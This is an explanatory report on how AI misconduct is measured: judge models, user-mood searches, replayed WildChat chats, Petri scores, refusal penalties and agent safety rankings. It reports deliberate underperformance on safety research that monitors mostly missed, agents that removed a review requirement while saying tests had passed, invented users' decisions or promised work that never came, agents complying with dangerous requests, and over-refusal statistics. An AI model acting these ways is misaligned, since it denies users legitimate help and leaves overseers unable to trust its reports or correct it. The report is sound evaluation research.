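The August researchers tried to reduce such errors with a second judge. Claude Opus 5 read every session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each severe finding, making the strongest case for innocence before deciding whether to uphold it. In the example, a second judge that rejected 80% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones would leave 171 true findings and about 20 false ones. The measured rate would be 1.9%, close to the true rate, and only about one finding in ten would be wrong.

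A second judge that reads only flagged sessions can't catch cases the first one missed. The researchers found lies by omission especially hard to detect. A judge has to check the whole session to establish that an agent never ran a required review, while a single line of output may be enough to reveal a false statement.

Judging errors can also affect some models more than others. An agent that writes long reports may get more false alarms than one that writes only "done", because the judge has more claims to check. A misconduct ranking therefore needs human checks on a sample of each model's sessions, including sessions the judge did not flag.

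### Using users' reactions to choose where to look

Companies with millions of conversations can start with those in which something seems to have gone wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything that might have caused the change. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it.

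Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. This makes a search more efficient, but it can still miss most of the misconduct. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest:

| | Mood worsens | No such change |
|---|---|---|
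| Conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Violations | 100 | 950 |

Searching only the first group would miss about 90% of the violations, so the method is much better for finding new kinds of fault than for estimating how common they are, which requires a random sample.

A user's mood can also worsen for good reasons, such as an accurate answer that contains bad news. It may stay high when a model confirms a false belief, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations suggest.

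The table compares what users could notice in five of Sheahan's cases and the two coding sessions described above.

| What the AI model did | What the user could notice | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave details of the wrong earthquake and denied there had been one nearby | They had felt a strong earthquake | Outdated sources |
| Promised to keep working in the background | Hours passed and nothing arrived | Contradictory statements about progress |
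| Wrote an Excel program that deleted whole rows | Their data disappeared when they ran it | An ambiguous request that the model hadn't clarified |
| Gave tactics for making a girl cry | Their own anxiety about whether she would reply | The likely harm to the girl |
| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card | Nothing obviously wrong, since they had asked for it | Signs of a romance scam |
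| Invented the user's design decisions | Nobody had asked them anything | 16 empty replies |
| Removed a review requirement | A message that tests had passed and the merge was under way | The commands that removed and restored it |

Users noticed a fault when it conflicted with something they had experienced, such as an earthquake or a long wait. They had less reason to complain when the person at risk was someone else. In the gift-card case, OpenAI's search found the conversation partly by luck. The messages the user wanted rewritten contained increasingly desperate pleas for money, which the judge model classified as the user's own distress.

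The search can also compare models. Sheahan found that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve tone, but GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest. These findings match users' public comments and OpenAI's release notes, so the judges seem to detect real differences. But people often chose which model to use, and those who stayed with GPT-4o may have differed from other users in what they asked for and what upset them.

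More capable judges also find more misconduct. On a test with severity ratings from human experts, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than the still older o1, mainly because the newer judges missed fewer problems. A company that upgrades its judge could therefore record more misconduct even if its chatbot had improved. To measure a trend, it would have to run the same judge on old and new conversations.

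### Replaying old conversations with new models

Outsiders can't normally search a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats with identifying details removed.

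Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final answer for about 100,000 of these conversations. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check the answers for 19 kinds of fault, from encouraging self-harm to lying about tools, then compared the fault rates with those in roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations for each model.

Replaying conversations gives every model the same messages, so differences between models can't come from differences between their users. Real messages also give models fewer signs of a test than artificial prompts do. But each model writes only the last answer, and an older model wrote the earlier ones. The method therefore can't show how a model might mislead someone over many turns, or how the user would have reacted to the new answer. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Arena also reused real requests in December 2026 to test 15 open-weight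 models for safety.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average, so a prediction of 0.1% might mean a true rate of 0.03% or 0.3%. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11, which for a prediction of 0.1% is a range of 0.009% to 1.1%. The errors were 1.86 times as large as when OpenAI predicted from its own recent conversations, a modest increase given that the public data were two to three years old.

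Some of that success was easy to achieve because the rates covered four orders of magnitude, so a method could do fairly well just by predicting which faults were common and which were rare. Predicting which model has more of a given fault is harder. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each kind of fault, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. For comparison, two rankings of five models that differ only by swapping the first and third models have a correlation of 0.6 and order 3 of the 10 pairs differently.

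This is far better than chance, but choosing between two similar models on that basis would be risky. GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to use a search tool as a calculator. Encouragingly, it did this about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, even though the older models that wrote the original answers did not.

Sheahan and Carroll linked six kinds of fault to agents, including false claims about finished work and promises to work in the background. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for much of that gap. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The "real use" in the comparison was also mostly ordinary chat in ChatGPT,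 so the study provides even less evidence about coding agents that work for hours.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error across all misconduct categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. If a model expresses doubts in its reasoning and then calls its answer certain, someone who sees only the answer can't detect the contradiction.

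The study tests whether old public conversations can stand in for current private ones, but it doesn't test whether the judge is right. If a judge misses half of the false claims in both sets, the two rates will agree, but both will be half the true rate. Human checks are still needed to establish how much misconduct there is.

### The match with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. They had the models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour. This time they gave the judge no fixed list of faults, because the companies have different rules about what their models may do.

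They compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. These conversations are designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. For the 11 models with both kinds of score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

That is surprisingly close agreement between ordinary chats and conversations designed to provoke the worst behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. If so, searching ordinary conversations, which takes few resources, would provide useful evidence about serious misconduct. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, even though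 its scenarios are meant to provoke rarer and more serious ones. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality.

Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by comparing the WildChat ranking with just Petri's scores for deception or resistance to oversight. The first explanation would be more likely if the correlation stayed high among models of similar general quality, and the second if it disappeared.

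The rankings probably also match partly because newer models tended to do better under both methods. Two measures that improve with each generation will rank a mix of old and new models similarly, even if they measure different faults. Comparing models released within the same few months would be a harder test.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models, since it is one itself and Arena found that judge models prefer their own answers. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias. The match with Petri, which comes from a competitor, is stronger evidence against a large bias, though it covers only 11 of the 15 models.

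### What it means to find no cases

A search that finds no misconduct doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each session independently has a chance p of containing misconduct, the chance of finding none in n sessions is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n if n sessions contain no cases.

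The table applies the rule to the searches described above. The first row assumes that Arena's sessions were spread evenly over the 27 models.

| Search | Sessions or answers | Highest likely rate if there were no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Index, each model | 3,300 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Coding sessions, all models | 8,600 | 1 in 2,900 |
| WildChat comparison across companies, each model | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
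| WildChat study of OpenAI's models, each model | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

A model with a perfect record in the Alignment Index could thus still misbehave in one session in 1,100. Agent Mode had 128,244 sessions in one week around its launch. If that model had handled all of them, it could have misbehaved in more than 100. To show that a model's rate of misbehavior is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million sessions without a case.

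One case in 100,000 sessions suggests a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high or a small fraction of that. Finding one case for one model and none for another is therefore little evidence that their rates differ.

The rule also holds only if the judge recognises every case. If it finds only half of them, the upper limit doubles. A clean result sets no limit on how often a model commits misconduct that the judge can't recognise at all. The limit also doesn't apply to kinds of session that weren't searched. A model might never delete a file in 100,000 chats because it had no access to files.

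## Whether user scores follow hazardous capabilities and safeguards

Searching ordinary sessions for misconduct reveals little about hazardous capabilities and safeguards, because few users ask for anything dangerous. User scores might still be indirect evidence about both if the models people prefer are also more capable or have stronger safeguards.

### Votes and general capability

Across a wide range of models, more capable models tend to win more user votes. A model that misunderstands questions and writes broken code loses to one that doesn't. If more capable models also tended to be safer, a user ranking would give some information about safety.

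Ren and colleagues studied this second link in *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, as Petrova and Burden (2026) explain in *Pressure Reveals Character*. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer can therefore present a more capable model as a safer one. MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability.

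Petrova and Burden made a similar comparison for Prolific's test of alignment, which covers honesty, manipulation, resistance to oversight and other behaviour. Across 19 models, its scores correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in the scores (0.72² ≈ 52%). With so few models, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9.

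Suppose votes correlate at 0.8 with capability, and capability is the only thing connecting votes with alignment. Given the 0.72 correlation between capability and alignment, the correlation between votes and alignment would be 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58, so votes would account for a third of the variation in alignment. They would help somewhat in comparing a model from 2023 with a current one, but much less in comparing the leading models with each other.

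The reason is that correlations shrink when the models are similar. If s is the spread in votes due to capability and n is the spread due to everything else, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + n²)

A correlation of 0.9 across all models means s is about 2.1 times n. If capability varies only a tenth as much among the leading models, s is about 0.21 times n and the correlation falls to 0.2, even though voters judge the same way as before.

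Today's leaders fit this pattern. OpenAI placed much higher in Epoch's index than in Arena's text votes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is another example. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But in Arena's text votes for 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家, Muse Wonder (Max) was fourth with 1511 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) was 29th with 1482. At that gap, users would prefer Muse Wonder 54% of the time.

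Even a strong correlation between user scores and capability would be a mixed sign about safety, because more capable models may behave better on average but can also do more harm if someone gets past their safeguards.

### Hacking ability in two Kimi models

General capability is also an unreliable guide to any particular hazard. In July 2026 Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index and first in Arena's web development ranking, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In a British and American study the same month, it scored 32.2% on hacking, far below the 76.2% average for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

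Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). That was still far above Kimi K3's score of 33%.

Arena's text scores, from IT之家's reports for the week to 15 November and the week after, contain no sign of the change.

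| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | 33% | 81% |
| Text score, 9 to 15 November | 1487 | 1485 |
| Text score, 16 to 22 November | 1488 | 1482 |

Users slightly preferred the model that was worse at hacking, though a gap of 6 points means they would choose it only 50.9% of the time. Other changes may have cancelled out any votes the stronger model gained from better hacking. Arena has no public score for a version trained with the cyberattack material, so nobody can check directly whether voters would have noticed the drop from 90.5% to 81%. But a rise of 48 percentage points had no visible effect on the votes, so a fall of 9.5 would probably have none either.

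One reason is that few people ask for help with hacking. For a safety test in December 2026, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, including some about fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations, or 0.4%. If a new model won 70% of the votes on such requests and its predecessor won 30%, that improvement would raise its overall win rate by only 0.16 percentage points, or about one rating point.

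Few voters ask a model to write an attack, and those who do can seldom tell whether it works, because they would have to run it against a real or simulated target. When a filter blocks the request, voters see the same refusal whether or not the model could have written a working attack.

Specialised tests avoid these problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI also warns that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Users' experience of Moonshot's own version of Kimi would then be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a modified copy.

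### Poor work that looks like a hard task

Users may also fail to notice when a model holds back an ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when described as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap between the two.

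A person who asks for one piece of research sees only one of the two results. Even at its best, the model failed on 84% of the items, so another failure looks like evidence the task was hard. A tester would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming the items are independent.

The problem would be even harder to see in an average over all users. If one session in 1,000 involved safety research, a drop of 6 percentage points in those sessions would lower the overall success rate by 0.006 percentage points. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour too.

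The staff were also users, and their specific observations gave OpenAI something to investigate, much as complaints about Claude helped Anthropic find its bugs. But a controlled comparison was needed to show that the description of the task made a difference. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but did not find the exact cause.

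OpenAI also said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, openly refusing would arguably have been right. Voters would probably have marked down a refusal more than a mediocre attempt, because they can see when a model refuses.

### What a refusal costs

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the penalty for refusals in 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier for the rest. The classifier distinguished between refusals on ethical grounds, refusals on technical grounds (such as having no access to today's gold price), and answers that raised a concern but still attempted the task.

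The last column counts a tie as half a win, as Arena does.

| Answer | Share of answers | Won | Tied | Lost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | 51.5% |
| Attempt with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 52% |
| Attempt with a technical warning | 5.7% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 45.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 35.5% |

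Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the classifier sorted 88% of its test cases correctly, and any ordinary answers it mistook for refusals would have raised the refusals' win rate.

An ethical refusal thus scored 23 percentage points lower than an ordinary answer. The next table shows roughly how much a model's score would fall if it refused more often but otherwise did about as well as its rivals.

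| Additional prompts refused | Fall in win rate | Fall in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.6 |
| 2.7% | 0.6 points | 4 |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 16 |

Refusing the 0.4% of requests that resemble those in Arena's safety test would barely lower a model's score. Refusing one prompt in ten would lower it by nearly half the gap between first and fifteenth place in November's text ranking. These estimates rely on votes for much older models, and today's voters may react differently.

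The effect on market share could be larger, because people can take their dangerous requests elsewhere. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to build a discrete choice model, which estimates how people choose between options based on how much they value each one's features. In this model, people decide whether to make a risky request and which AI model they prefer, given that some may refuse.

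They found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more. This let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Suppose people prefer a proprietary model for 70% of ordinary requests but only 30% of risky ones, because it often refuses those. If one request in ten is risky, its share is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

If both models had to follow the same rules and people then preferred the proprietary one for 70% of all requests, the open model's share would fall from 34% to 30%. Kireyev and Vitorino likewise conclude that uniform rules could concentrate the market further.

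The study's market shares come from votes on a free site, so they leave out the prices and contracts that affect real sales. Still, the study suggests that a model can gain users simply because its rivals turned them away.

### Partial answers and mistaken refusals

A model can often withhold the dangerous part of an answer and still be useful. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged different ways of handling potentially harmful questions. Answers that gave general information but no usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made very little difference.

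Pasch's figures fit this, since answers with an ethical warning did as well as ordinary answers, but those answers were not necessarily safe. In one, the model wrote that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula the user wanted. A vote doesn't show whether a warning was followed by harmless general advice or by all the information a criminal needs.

Users sometimes have good reason to prefer a model that answers over one that refuses, such as when a novelist asks how a fictional burglar might enter a house or a programmer asks how to kill a frozen program. Many of the refusals in Pasch's sample were responses to prompts that an automatic filter had not flagged as unsafe, including prompts about dark humour and cheating in video games. Users were more tolerant of a refusal when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the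 refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

If truly dangerous requests are as rare as Arena's selection suggests, a model that refuses 3% of prompts is probably refusing mostly harmless ones. Users who vote against it would then have a fair complaint, which is a strong reason not to treat the whole vote penalty as hostility to safety.

User votes don't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests or harmless ones. Suppose model A refuses every dangerous request and no others, while model B helps with all the dangerous ones and refuses an equal number of harmless ones. Both lose votes for the same number of refusals. Users would tolerate A's refusals more, but that would add less than one point to A's rating.

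Tests can separately score how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are unsafe. The lab has results for 81 models and lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index in December. It combines a test of whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks with four public tests of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

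### Arena's test of 15 open-weight models

Arena published a safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. It put each of 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models, five times per model, in an environment with no internet connection. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had helped. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents complied in about 15% of runs on average.

The report names three of the models. The table shows their results alongside Arena's user rankings, using IT之家's figures for November and Arena's log of additions up to 26 October.

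| Model | Complied with dangerous requests | Text votes | Web development votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | Not added by 26 October | Not added by 26 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | 29th | 12th |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | Not added by 26 October | Below 12th |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model in web development, at 12th, so MiniMax's model must have ranked lower. These are the only two of the three named models that can be compared in the same user ranking. Users liked Kimi K3.1 Pro better, and it was also the safer of the two, but two unrelated rankings would put a single pair in the same order half the time.

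The safety differences are too large to be due to chance. The gap between Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost four times its standard error, even when the five runs of each request are counted as one observation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused most of the dangerous requests even though it is among the best open-weight models at hacking.

Repeating a request made compliance more likely. In five attempts, the models complied at least once with an average of 28.8% of requests, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. The MiniMax model's single-run compliance rate was 44.2%. If every request had that chance of success on each independent attempt, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. It therefore seems to consistently refuse some requests and accept others, so persistence helps an attacker less than the single-run rate suggests. A blind vote can't reveal this pattern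 because it covers only one answer from each model.

The models complied with 18.9% of requests involving scams and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. They complied far more often when they began by using a tool (26.9%) than by writing a reply (2.1%). Given the 15% average, about half of all runs must have begun with a tool. The difference doesn't prove that making a model write first would prevent harm, since a model may be more likely to write first when it has already recognised the danger.

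In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action. A user who read only the final message would think the safeguard had worked. The action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but someone has to read the whole record to find out.

Arena calls the test a preview. It left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next, and no person followed up on the agents' replies.

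Other testers already cover closed models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found sharp differences in safety among seven leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Gemini 4 Neon ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in Arena's Coding Index in November. This is the opposite of the pattern in the two open-weight models.

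### Prolific's 904 scenarios

The alignment test that Petrova and Burden describe covers more models, with 24 tested on 904 scenarios, many of which involve several turns or simulated tools. In one, a user presents a flawed business plan, and the model has to maintain its criticism after the user mentions having worked at a startup programme. Some scenarios add pressure only if the model starts to give way.

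Claude Opus 4.5 scores each conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 is a pass. When people rated 50 of the conversations, their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those from Opus 4.5. Claude models took first and second place, and in a separate check Petrova and Burden found negligible bias towards them in the scoring.

The scores differed with statistical confidence in 78% of model pairs, whereas participants on Prolific's HUMAINE panel mostly rated the models as tied on safety.

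Even the best models scored lower when the scenarios included attacks on their safeguards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the overall leader, averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to such attacks. A user who never tries to get around the safeguards won't see this weakness.

Four of the 24 models also have places in the user rankings described earlier.

| Model | Place in Prolific's test | Scenarios passed | Place with users |
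|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3rd | 87.1% | 108th, Arena text, November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 12th | 64.0% | 101st, Arena text, November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14th | 62.4% | 1st, HUMAINE |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 22nd | 49.1% | 1st, an earlier compar:IA ranking |

Two models that led user rankings placed in the lower half of the alignment test. One of them, Mistral Medium 3.1, led the French ranking but passed fewer than half of the test's scenarios. However, the user rankings cover different people, dates and competitors, so first place in one isn't equivalent to first place in another.

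Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o can be compared within one user ranking. Arena's voters rated GPT-4o slightly higher, but GPT-5.2's pass rate on Prolific's scenarios was 23 percentage points higher. The comparison is imperfect because Arena ranked GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting and a March 2025 chat version of GPT-4o, and Prolific may have tested different versions.

Four matches are too few for a useful correlation. Arena's ranking covers 427 models and probably includes most of the other 20, so researchers could calculate a correlation for nearly the whole set. As with the Petri comparison, comparing models of similar age and capability would be a harder test.
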